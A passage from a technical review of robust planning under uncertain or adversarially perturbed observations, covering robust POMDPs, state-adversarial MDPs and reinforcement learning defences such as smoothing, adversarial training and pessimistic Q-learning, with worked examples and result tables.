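In an ordinary discounted MDP, this distinction makes no difference if nature chooses the probabilities for each state and action independently. The agent's best policy then depends only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when a state recurs. In a POMDP, the agent uses memory and may act differently on two visits to the same state, so nature can do more harm by changing the probabilities between visits. In the rover problem, for example, the worst texture error depended on the size reading the rover remembered.

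Bovy and colleagues prove that the degree of stickiness can change the optimal value, using a small example with a value of 66⅔ under full stickiness and 65½ under zero stickiness. The order of play can matter far more. In another of their examples, nature sets a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, and the figures they report correspond to a choice between an action worth 300p and one worth 300(1 − p).

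| | Nature's best choice | Agent's best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature chooses p after seeing the action | 0.1 or 0.9, whichever hurts more | Any | 30 |
| Nature chooses p without seeing the action | 0.5 | Each action with probability 0.5 | 150 |

If nature sees the action before choosing p, it can always make that action worth 30, so all policies are equally good. If nature does not see the action, the agent can guarantee 150 by choosing each action with equal probability, because the average of 300p and 300(1 − p) is 150 for every p. The example is fully observable, so the effect does not depend on hidden states. It arises because the same p governs both actions. Bovy and colleagues show that it can persist when nature's choices are partly independent.

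Algorithms for robust POMDPs often make these assumptions without stating them. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods. Four let nature choose the model again at every step after seeing the agent's action, and two fix the model at the start. One of the four, Soroush Saghafian's 2018 method, defines its problem with a single fixed model but solves it as if nature could choose again at every step. A designer who picks an algorithm therefore also chooses which kind of drift to guard against, and may get a much more cautious policy than a fixed calibration error requires.

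Bovy and colleagues also turn every robust POMDP into a two-player game in which each player may see only part of the state. They use this to prove that an optimal policy always exists when the number of steps is finite. It is still not known whether one always exists when the number of steps is unlimited and future rewards are discounted.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that the translation also works in the other direction. They consider goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger instead of collecting rewards, and let nature choose new probabilities at every step from sets with finitely many corner points. In the game, nature picks a corner, and it can produce any point in the set by choosing among the corners at random. Conversely, the opponent's possible moves in a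 game become the corners of a set of probabilities. The translation takes polynomial time, so results about such games carry over to robust POMDPs.

An algorithm can decide whether an agent can be sure of avoiding a danger whatever nature does, though it may take exponential time. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can avoid the danger with at least a given probability. If the agent and nature both see the state, the first question takes linear time and the second becomes decidable.

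### How robust planners search

Since exact solutions are out of reach in general, practical planners look for good finite-state controllers. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, alternate between improving the policy and finding the model that hurts it most. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, repeats four steps:

1. It computes an approximate policy for one model from the set and simulates it.
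2. It trains a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, to imitate that policy.
3. It groups the network's memory states into a small number of nodes, which gives a finite-state controller.
4. It calculates the controller's worst-case cost exactly and uses a linear program to select a bad model for the next round.

The guarantee depends on calculating the policy's performance exactly. This is possible for a finite-state controller because its performance can be found by solving a finite set of equations, while a neural network's performance can only be estimated by simulation. As in the non-sticky test, the calculation lets nature's choices depend on the memory node, so the true worst case under a fixed model is no worse than the reported one.

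Galesloot and colleagues tested the algorithm on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and three grid worlds with moving opponents. In the aircraft problem, the set allows the probability that the pilot responds, and the probability that the other aircraft changes direction, to range from 0.6 to 0.8. The table compares worst-case costs, where lower is better, for two of the four problems. The rival method, sequential convex programming, requires the designer to fix the number of memory nodes in advance.

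| Method | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| rFSCNet, up to 9 nodes, median of 20 runs | 103.3 | 37.6 |
| Sequential convex programming, 3 nodes | 116.0 | 38.0 |
| Sequential convex programming, 9 nodes | 116.6 | 39.8 |
| Lower bound, if the agent could see the state | 94.2 | 31.2 |

No policy for the aircraft problem can have a worst-case cost below 94.2, so rFSCNet's median policy is at most 9.1 worse than the best possible policy. The rival three-node policy could be up to 21.8 worse than the best. Part of each gap can't be removed because it comes from hidden information.

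Training on the worst models did not always help. In Evade, some policies trained without accounting for the uncertainty did as well or better. In Avoid, a policy trained only on the highest probabilities in the set did slightly better than rFSCNet, perhaps because those probabilities were close to the worst case. rFSCNet's weakest result was on Intercept, where the rival method with three nodes did better. Intercept rewards gathering information, and rFSCNet learns from a policy that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step.

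These tests included uncertainty only in the transitions. The method can in principle handle an uncertain sensor through the conversion described above, but the tests provide no direct evidence of how well it does so.

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, instead assume full stickiness, meaning that one model from a finite list supplied by the designer is the true one throughout. They argue that letting the environment change completely at every step can be too conservative. Their planner, RFPG, finds the model on which the current controller does worst, adjusts the controller's probabilities to improve it on that model, and repeats. It exploits what the models have in common, so it doesn't have to check them one by one, and it can handle lists of more than 100,000. Its policies were more robust than the baselines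 and also did better on models outside its training list.

If the model stays fixed, a controller can learn which model it faces. In one small example, an agent must cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places, and it can tell only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. A policy designed for any one position hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. RFPG's controller has two memory nodes and uses its readings to work out which layout it is in. Its chance of a collision is at most about 2% in any of the three layouts.

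The same approach could protect against an unknown calibration error. The designer would list the plausible versions of the sensor, and the controller could learn from its early readings which one it has. This works only if the error stays the same long enough for the controller to recognise it and the versions produce noticeably different readings.

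## Can the framework describe errors chosen by an adversary?

Someone feeding a car false GPS positions may know its policy and can choose the errors that do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues modelled this in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that an adversary may show the agent in place of s. These are usually states close to s, such as all positions within the normal error of a GPS receiver.

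At each step the adversary sees the true state s and picks a state ν(s) from B(s). The agent sees only ν(s) and takes action a with probability π(a | ν(s)). The reward and the next state depend on a and on the true state s. A false position therefore affects the car only by changing the agent's action, which may make the car turn into a wall.

### Finding the worst attack on a given policy

If the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. It sees the true state, its actions are the states it may show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It therefore has a best attack that needs neither memory nor randomness. The value of the policy under that attack obeys the recursion

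V(s) = min_{ŝ in B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

A designer can start from any values and repeatedly apply the formula to every state. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, so they converge to the policy's exact worst-case values. Choosing a good policy is much harder than evaluating one in this way.

### Three states in a ring

Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty with a small example. In each of three states, the agent can stay or move on to the next state in the ring. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any state at any time. (The paper's printed list of transitions differs in places, but its values fit this version.)

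| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | Worst case from state 2 | Worst case from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move out of state 1, then stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Without an adversary, the first policy is optimal and earns 100 from every state. The adversary can make the agent take the wrong action every time by showing it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. Any other deterministic policy that stays after one reading and moves after another fails in the same way, so the only deterministic policies left are "always stay" and "always move".

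Choosing between staying and moving by coin toss earns 50 from every state. "Always stay" does worse from state 1, and "always move" does worse everywhere, so no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from all three states. In an ordinary MDP, there is always a deterministic policy that does at least as well as a randomized one from every state.

Allowing random choices does not produce a best policy either. To be best from every state, a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires staying there whatever it reads. Since the adversary can show any reading in any state, the policy would also stay in state 1 and earn nothing, while the coin toss earns 50 from there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every state.

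They also prove an upper limit on the damage. The adversary can only make the agent act as it would in another state of B(s), so a policy that acts almost alike across B(s) cannot lose much. If d is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities at s and at any state in B(s), and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, the loss is at most

2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · R_max · d

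Several training methods penalise d for this reason. The coin toss has d = 0 and loses nothing. The limit is very loose for other policies. In the example it is 19,802d, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if d is below about 0.005.

### Is the adversary just another noise kernel?

In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues' claim that a POMDP cannot describe worst-case errors. They treat the SA-MDP as a special case of their own noisy model in which the noise kernel gives probability 1 to a single reading in each state.

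Jarne Ornia and colleagues are right if the adversary's rule is fixed, since the rule then serves as the observation function of an ordinary POMDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a single agent, and *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves it for teams of agents. Han and colleagues add that a fixed rule removes no information if it shows a different state for each true state.

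A problem arises when the designer uses that POMDP to choose a new policy. Suppose the agent in the three-state example learns the rule the adversary used against it. It now moves when it reads "2" and stays when it reads "1", and again earns 100 from every state. The adversary's best response is to show the true state in states 1 and 2, and "2" in state 3. The agent then earns nothing, although its sensor is now right in two of the three states. Each policy has its own worst kernel, so a policy that is optimal against one kernel may fail completely against the next.

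An observation kernel can give the correct value of the game between agent and adversary and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose that in the tiger problem an agent with perfect hearing hears one growl and must then open a door, but an adversary can make the growl seem to come from the other door. If the adversary does this with probability 1/2, the growl is useless and every agent earns −45 on average. Every policy therefore earns −45 in the POMDP with this kernel, so opening the door opposite the growl is optimal there. But an adversary that always reversed the growl would lead that agent to the tiger every time, for −100, while an agent that ignored the growl would still average −45.

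The POMDP framework can describe an adversary whose rule is known and fixed, but it cannot be used to design a policy against one that will adapt. Robust POMDPs can be used for this, and Zhang and colleagues describe the SA-MDP as a version of a robust POMDP, with a set of observation functions instead of a single one.

### A game with unequal information

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary responds after seeing it. The adversary also knows the true state, while the agent sees only what the adversary shows it.

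Randomness can help in this game even when memory cannot. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming it. The adversary may show the true number or the next one in the cycle, so a reading of "2" means that the state is 2 or 1. An agent that picks one of the two possible states at random is right half the time, whatever the adversary does. A deterministic agent is guaranteed to be right in only one state out of three, because the adversary knows how it will answer each reading. In a POMDP, by contrast, an agent with a correct belief never needs to randomise.

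McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, model the agent and the adversary as taking turns within each time step. The adversary may corrupt the state, the sensor reading, the action or the reward, and the agent must act without seeing what the adversary has done. An adversary that knows the environment and the policy can compute its best attack in polynomial time. But computing the agent's best defence is NP-hard, even to approximate for an agent that uses no memory, because defending against a single fixed attack already means solving a POMDP.

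An adversary that falsifies sensor readings does not change the world, but it is harder to plan against than one that alters the agent's actions or moves it to another state, because false readings hide the true state. If the agent can see the true state, McMahan and colleagues can compute the best defence in polynomial time, even against those other attacks.

The test used a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the agent had 20 steps to reach the opposite corner and the adversary could act only in two areas. The ordinary best policy earned a reward of 3 without an attack and −100 when the adversary falsified its position. The defended policy still earned 3 because it took a path between the two areas, so it never had to interpret false readings.

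### What the agent can gain from memory

The 2020 theorems cover only memoryless policies, and Zhang and colleagues left policies that use the past to later work. Memory helps a great deal in the three-state example, where an agent that knows its starting state can count its moves, which always succeed, and earn 100 from any state without using the sensor.

An agent that does not know its starting state can pick 0, 1 or 2 at random, make that many moves and then stay for ever. This earns about 66.3 from every starting state, while no memoryless policy can guarantee more than 60.7. But even with memory, no policy is best from all three states. "Always stay" is still optimal from states 2 and 3 but earns nothing from state 1. This trade-off exists because the agent does not know its starting state, and it also arises in a POMDP with a useless sensor.

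POMDP theory avoids the problem by defining the best policy relative to a given starting belief. Han and colleagues do the same for the adversarial case by averaging a policy's worst-case values across starting states, weighted by each state's probability. They prove that some memoryless policy maximises this average when there are finitely many states and actions. In the ring, this policy is to always stay if the three starting states are equally likely, and to move about 10% of the time if the agent always starts in state 1.

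Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether memory helps on a grid with traps, where an adversary could report any neighbouring square as the agent's position. The adversary made the policy that was best without an adversary run into a trap repeatedly. They then held the adversary's rule fixed and solved the resulting POMDP with SARSOP, which produced a controller with eight memory nodes that earned almost the full reward. The controller was designed for that one adversary, which had fitted its attack to the old policy, so the test does not show how the controller would do against a new attack.

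To cover every possible attack, Sun and Zheng replace the probabilities in the belief with the set of states that are still possible. After each action, the agent works out every state that could follow, then removes those from which the adversary could not have produced the new reading. Suppose a GPS reading may be wrong by up to one metre either way. A reading of 5 leaves positions 4, 5 and 6. The car then drives exactly one metre forward, so the possible positions become 5, 6 and 7. If the next reading is 8, the car must be at 7, 8 or 9, so only 7 remains. The adversary has revealed the car's exact position by switching from one extreme error to the other.

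The agent then applies the worst-case rule, choosing the action whose lowest value over the remaining states is highest. An adversary facing such an agent also benefits from memory. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained adversaries against this defence on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent's average score was −159 when the adversary could not see which states the agent considered possible, and −435 when it could. Testing a defence against adversaries that ignore the agent's memory can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

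### When the ordinary best policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, identify a case in which reward and robustness do not conflict. They assume that the best action at s is also the best action at every state in B(s), so the adversary can change what the agent sees without changing which action is best. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy against every attack, from every state, and needs neither memory nor randomness.

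They argue that exceptions to the assumption are rare in complicated tasks, because they occur only near states where two actions are equally good or where the values jump. This is plausible for images, where a faint change to the pixels rarely turns one game position into another. For a continuous quantity, such as a position on a road, the assumption can hold everywhere only if one action is best everywhere. Otherwise, near any point where the best action changes, the adversary can show the agent a state where a different action is best.

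How often the agent is near such a boundary matters more than what share of the states lie there. A controller that balances a pole switches between pushing left and pushing right near the upright position, where the pole should spend most of its time. In Venkatesh and colleagues' tests on this task, even random errors of at most 0.05 in each reading cut the ordinary agent's average score from 500 to 291. Part of that drop may come from flaws in the agent's neural network, which Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

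### Random noise or worst case

The set B(s) specifies which errors are possible, but not how often they happen. A sensor that is wrong once in a million readings can have the same B(s) as one that is always wrong. In the endless tiger problem (with γ = 0.95), the growls are still useful when errors are random, but if an adversary may reverse any growl, they are worthless and the policy with the best guaranteed return is to listen forever.

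| Policy | 15% of growls wrong at random | Adversary reverses every growl |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door at a lead of two | 19.4 | −646 |
| Never open a door | −20 | −20 |

If the growls are either noisy or reversed throughout, the ordinary policy is better on average when the chance of an attack is below about 6%. A designer who doesn't know how likely an attack is cannot make this comparison.

A POMDP is the right model for errors caused by heat, wear or dust, with a set of possible sensor models if the error rates are uncertain. The worst-case model suits a sensor that someone has a motive to deceive. It can also be used to check a policy that relies on an ordinary sensor. If the recursion above gives a memoryless policy an acceptable value, no pattern of errors within B(s) can push the policy's value below that. If the value is too low, the pattern of errors responsible may be one that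 no natural fault would produce.

Sun and Zheng prove that when rewards and transitions change gradually with the state and later rewards are discounted, planning for the worst case lowers performance, relative to the best attack-free performance, by an amount at most proportional to the size of the allowed error. The agent may plan for a state up to twice the allowed error away from the true one, because the true state and the imagined worst state may lie on opposite sides of the reading.

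The table compares ordinary Q-learning agents with agents that use the worst-case rule. In the two video games, Pong and Freeway, the worst-case agent first uses a generative model to clean up the image. On the 5 × 5 grid and its continuous version, each agent faces attacks from adversaries matched to it.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Worst-case rule, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Worst-case rule, attacked |
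|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 7.4 | −687 | −612 | −435 |
| Continuous version of the grid | 4.1 | 3.7 | −20.8 | 2.0 |
| Pong | 21 | 19.9 | −21 | 19.3 |
| Freeway | 34 | 28.8 | 0 | 28.8 |

On the 5 × 5 grid, each step subtracts 1 point, a gold square adds 10 and a bomb subtracts 10. The adversary may report that the agent is on a neighbouring square. In about 70% of its runs without an attack, the cautious agent reached the limit of 1,000 steps, because it kept avoiding squares from which it might have stepped on the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 500 agents with the full method, and 268 of them scored lower without an attack than against any of 21 trained adversaries.

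Honest readings did so much harm because they gave the agent no new information. In the middle of the grid, an honest reading leaves the true square and its four neighbours possible. When the agent moves, all five possible squares shift with it, and the next honest reading allows the same five. The set of possible squares averaged 3.6 without an attack and 2.5 with one, because false readings are often inconsistent with the agent's own moves.

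Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rule only when the set is still large or the best actions are close in value. On their grid, the first condition would make the agent more cautious when nobody is attacking. Readings that contradict the agent's movements would be a better sign of an attack, but an adversary that knew this could avoid such contradictions by keeping its error constant.

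## How are learned policies made robust to perturbed inputs, and does it work?

Many learned policies are neural networks that designers train on exact states in a simulator and then run on slightly wrong sensor readings. A walking robot's policy, for example, maps joint angles and speeds to motor commands. No general method solves the state-adversarial MDP, so designers use training methods that make the networks less sensitive to altered inputs and judge the results by experiment.

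The damage depends heavily on whether the errors are random. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a policy trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, averaged a score of 3,081 with exact readings, 2,923 with random errors, and 79 under the strongest attack.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues traced such losses to two weaknesses. The network may react strongly to input changes that should make no difference, as image classifiers often do. The policy itself may also be unsafe, for example because it passes so close to a trap that any misreading is dangerous. Making the network smoother fixes only the first weakness. Some errors also destroy information that every policy needs, and no training method can recover the resulting loss.

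### Penalising changes of action

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed to penalise a policy during training if it acts differently on similar readings. Such a penalty lowers their upper limit on the loss under attack, which grows with the total variation distance between the action probabilities at s and those at the states in B(s). Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is never more than √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A PPO policy for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μ(s), and the covariance matrix C is the same in every state. The penalty is then

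½ Σ_s max_{ŝ in B(s)} (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where the sum runs over the states the agent visits. With a single motor, the expression inside the maximum is the squared shift in the average command, measured in standard deviations. If a permitted error can shift the command by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 and the total variation distance is at most 0.5. (Its exact value is 0.38.)

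In each round of training, the algorithm runs the policy and records the states. For each state, it looks for the permitted reading that changes the average action most. It then adjusts the network to raise the estimated reward minus κ times the penalty, where κ is a weight chosen by the designer.

The search in the middle step cannot start at the true state and follow the slope, because the penalty is zero and flat there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper limit on the maximum penalty by replacing the network's nonlinear units with simpler functions that bound them. Making this limit small guarantees that the true maximum is also small.

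Video game agents often use a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. For a DQN, the penalty falls until the action that is best at the true state leads every other action by a small margin at every permitted reading.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks and four Atari games. They trained the smoothed robots with the noisy search and the smoothed game agents with projected gradient descent, a search that follows the slope without leaving the allowed set. The table gives average scores for five of the ten tasks. For the three robots in it, each attacked score is the robot's lowest across five kinds of attack.

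| Task | Ordinary, exact readings | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, exact readings | Smoothed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |

Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the smoothed agent's score is the highest possible. The ordinary agent's entire loss from pixel errors of this size was therefore avoidable. In Humanoid, smoothing also improved the score when readings were exact, so the ordinary policy was well below the best possible even without errors. Its score on exact readings is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much the errors hurt performance.

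Before this, several researchers had simply trained agents on attacked readings, as others do with image classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues did this for half the training steps, the Humanoid policy scored only 234 on exact readings and 98 under attack.

Smoothing has an inherent drawback, because a policy that ignores its sensor incurs no penalty. On Hopper, raising κ to 1 reduced the score on exact readings to 1,436. Scores under attack did not keep rising with κ either, which suggests that the remaining weakness was in the policy rather than in the network's sensitivity.

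### Training against a learned adversary

The 2020 results relied on hand-designed attacks. Finding the worst errors for a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn them. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that the earlier tests had been too easy. Against a stronger ordinary Ant policy, the most damaging earlier attack reduced the score to 268, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. The learned adversary also cut the smoothed policy's score under attack from 3,412 to 2,511.

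Zhang and colleagues then used the adversary in training. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), switches between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent. The agent faces a POMDP when the adversary is fixed, so memory should help. They therefore also trained policies with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a summary of past readings from step to step. The network is not given the belief update, so it has to learn what to remember.

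The table shows average scores under the most damaging attack found. For each entry, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, took the one with median robustness, and attacked it with more than a hundred adversaries.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Smoothing | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
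| Adversary in training | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Adversary and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Adversary, memory and smoothing | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |
| *Ordinary PPO, exact readings* | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| *All three defences, exact readings* | 3,291 | 3,842 | 5,359 | 6,157 |

Memory did little for policies trained on exact readings, as POMDP theory would suggest, because an agent that always sees the true state has no reason to learn to combine readings. Memory helped on all four tasks once the agent trained against an adversary. On Ant, where the state has 111 components, smoothing mattered much more than either memory or adversarial training, probably because a large network input offers more ways to provoke a needless change of action.

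Under attack, the best agents still lost between 16% and 46% of the score they got without an attack. These figures may understate the worst case, because an adversary that learns by trial and error can miss the most damaging perturbations. Smoothing the policy also needs fewer training steps than training two networks against each other, which took 5 million steps instead of 2 million on three of the tasks.

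### What has overtaken these methods

Later defences mostly refined these two ideas. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides current methods into those that add a penalty and those that train on attacked data. In the first group, WocaR-RL estimates the lowest value an adversary could force on the policy, without training an adversary. In the second, PA-ATLA simplifies the adversary's task by having it choose which action to provoke rather than choose a complete false state. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits this change with extending the approach to Atari games, whose images were too large for ATLA.

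*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, gives less encouraging results. It put 17 robust algorithms, including ATLA with and without smoothing, into one software library and tested them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The disturbances covered false readings, altered actions, changed physics and delays, and some tasks involved humanoid robots. The robust methods did better on average than standard ones, but the scores of both groups fell markedly as the disturbances grew.

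Chen and colleagues also found that the disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict which disturbances it handles well. A designer worried about sensor error therefore has to test several defences on the task itself. Robust training helped agents that kept interacting with their environment more than it helped agents that learned from a fixed dataset.

### Tracking the possible states

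Both kinds of training produce a network that must respond sensibly to whatever observation it receives. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning agent instead keeps a list of the states that are still possible and applies the worst-case rule to their learned values.

The method uses the same reasoning a second time in training. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s'. Pessimistic Q-learning moves it towards

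R + γ max_a' min_{m in M' ∩ B(s')} Q(m, a')

where M' is the updated list and m is any state still on it that an adversary could have shown in place of s'. Sun and Zheng showed that repeated updates of this kind need not settle down, because the update does not always shrink errors as the ordinary one does.

In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues tested which of the two uses protects the agent. If cautious training is enough, the agent could drop the list at use and act with as little computation as an ordinary one. They built a variant that gathers its data under attack with the cautious rule but learns ordinary values, then tested both sets of values under both rules. The table gives the results on the 5 × 5 grid, averaged over 500 training runs. The last column gives each agent's lowest score across 21 trained adversaries and the case with no adversary.

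| Values learned by | Rule at use | No attack | Lowest of 22 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest value at the reading | 7 | −969 |
| Variant (ordinary update, attacked data) | Highest value at the reading | 7 | −950 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Highest value at the reading | −15 | −976 |
| Variant (ordinary update, attacked data) | Worst case over the list | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Worst case over the list | −687 | −744 |

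Training on attacked data made almost no difference by itself. Switching to the worst-case rule at execution time improved the lowest score in 90% of runs with pessimistic values and 76% of runs with the variant's values. Pessimistic training added a smaller gain, and only when combined with the rule. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 235 around the average of −744.

All the scores in the last column are close to the minimum of about −1,000, which an agent gets if it never finds the gold. A plan that ignores the sensor, and so is unaffected by false readings, does far better. If the grid is drawn with the gold in the top row, the gold is in the second column from the right and the bomb is in the bottom row of that column. An agent that moves up four times, right three times and left once reaches the gold from every starting square, because the walls stop it from overshooting.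 It earns at least 3 and about 5 on average.

The worst-case rule misses this plan because it assigns values only to single squares. It therefore doesn't account for the benefit of moving towards a wall, which shortens the list of possible squares. A POMDP planner would, because it assigns values to beliefs, and a planner for this game could likewise assign values to whole lists. The study shows which part of the method matters, but the 5 × 5 grid is weak evidence that the method is a good defence.

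The rule worked better on the continuous version of the grid, where the agent moves 0.5 at a time and readings may be wrong by up to 0.25 in each direction. There the agent replaces the list with a rectangle that is certain to contain its true position. It shifts the rectangle with each move and narrows it with each new reading. Over ten training runs, this agent averaged 2.0 under a matched attack. An agent that applied the worst-case rule to every position consistent with the latest reading alone scored −26.0, worse than ordinary Q-learning at −20.8, and it did poorly even without an attack.

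So caution did not help without memory. Sun and Zheng had found the same on a 10 × 10 map, where their full method scored 176 and the worst-case rule without a list scored −71. In a smaller test with five runs, Venkatesh and colleagues again swapped the rules. With pessimistic values, the worst-case rule scored 0.8 under attack and the ordinary rule scored −15.4. With the variant's values, the scores were 1.9 and −17.0, so pessimistic training had no visible benefit on this task.

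The clearest result comes from CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500. Random sensor errors of up to 0.05 cut the ordinary agent's average from 500 to 291. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the same network, with no further training, but had the agent track a set of possible states and choose actions by the worst-case rule. It then scored 500 both with exact readings and with random errors. A perfect score is therefore possible with this noisy sensor, and the ordinary agent's entire 209-point loss came from acting on the latest reading alone.

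Further training with the pessimistic update made the CartPole agent slightly worse, and it scored 484 under random errors. One of the five trained agents did worse than its ordinary counterpart under every attack in the main comparison. The protection weakened at larger errors. In a test of two agents with errors of up to 0.10 in the pole's sensor, the worst score over nine attacks averaged 140. All the tracked sets used the exact equations of motion, which real designers seldom have.

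The rule also takes computing time, because the agent has to search the set before every action. Choosing an action this way took about 7 times as long as an ordinary decision on the 5 × 5 grid, twice as long on the continuous one and 34 times as long on CartPole. The CartPole decision still took only 1.1 milliseconds, so the delay would matter mainly for large networks or very fast control.

### When the errors are random

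A worn sensor gives a machine readings with random errors, often during training as well as in use. The smoothing method, however, assumes that the training data contain the true states. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, studied agents that never receive exact readings, even during training.

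Sun and colleagues compared ordinary DQN with distributional methods, which learn the whole probability distribution of the future reward instead of its average. DQN minimizes the squared error of its estimates, and the gradient of that error grows with its size, so one badly misread state can cause a very large update. The distributional method C51 divides the range of possible rewards into bins and learns a probability for each. They prove that the gradient of C51's loss with respect to the state's features has a fixed upper limit, however large the noise.

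The table shows what percentage of its noise-free score each method kept when its readings contained normally distributed noise throughout training. QRDQN is another distributional method.

| Task and noise (standard deviation) | DQN | QRDQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 0.05 | 44% | 55% | 67% |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 29% | 43% | 47% |
| Breakout, 0.01 | 59% | 81% | 147% |
| Breakout, 0.05 | About 0% | 73% | 89% |

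The CartPole figures come from 200 runs, but the Breakout figures come from only three. Distributional methods also did not always do better. On one humanoid task with small adversarial errors, an ordinary method kept 92.1% and its distributional version kept 91.8%. On CartPole with adversarial errors of 0.05, QRDQN did worse than DQN.

The 147% figure for C51 shows why a method's own noise-free score is a poor baseline. Noise cannot raise the best achievable score, because an agent with exact readings can always add noise to them itself. So unless the figure is an accident of three runs, the policy C51 learned from exact readings earned at most about two-thirds of what the game allows. Sun and colleagues suggest that the noise made the agent explore more. Their percentages combine the harm done by a noisy sensor with its effect on learning, so they show which method learns more steadily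 but don't measure how well any agent copes with noise.

None of these agents combines successive readings. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, had built one that does, using a learned version of the Kalman filter. One network predicts the mean and variance of the next state from the current estimate and the action, and the agent then corrects this prediction with the new reading, as a Kalman filter does. If a component of the reading is missing, the agent keeps the prediction for it, adjusted for any relation to the components that did arrive. The policy receives the mean and variance of the resulting estimate, so it can act differently when the estimate is uncertain.

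The designer supplies the sensor's noise level, and the prediction network learns from the noisy readings during policy training. The method is a belief update with a known Z and a learned T, simplified by treating every belief as a normal distribution.

The filter-based policy did better overall than policies with recurrent memory on eight simulated control tasks with up to 30% of the readings missing, even though the recurrent policies trained for ten times as many steps. Wang and colleagues think that missing and corrupted values make a recurrent network's memory unstable. No method balanced a double pendulum well when many readings were missing, perhaps because every component of that state is essential.

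The noise in these tests was small, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, so the tests are better evidence about missing readings than about wrong ones. When readings were exact and complete, the method also scored far higher than ordinary PPO on one task, HalfCheetah (4,156 against 1,549). Some of its advantage under noise may therefore come from faster learning rather than from the filter.

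### Guarantees and where they stop

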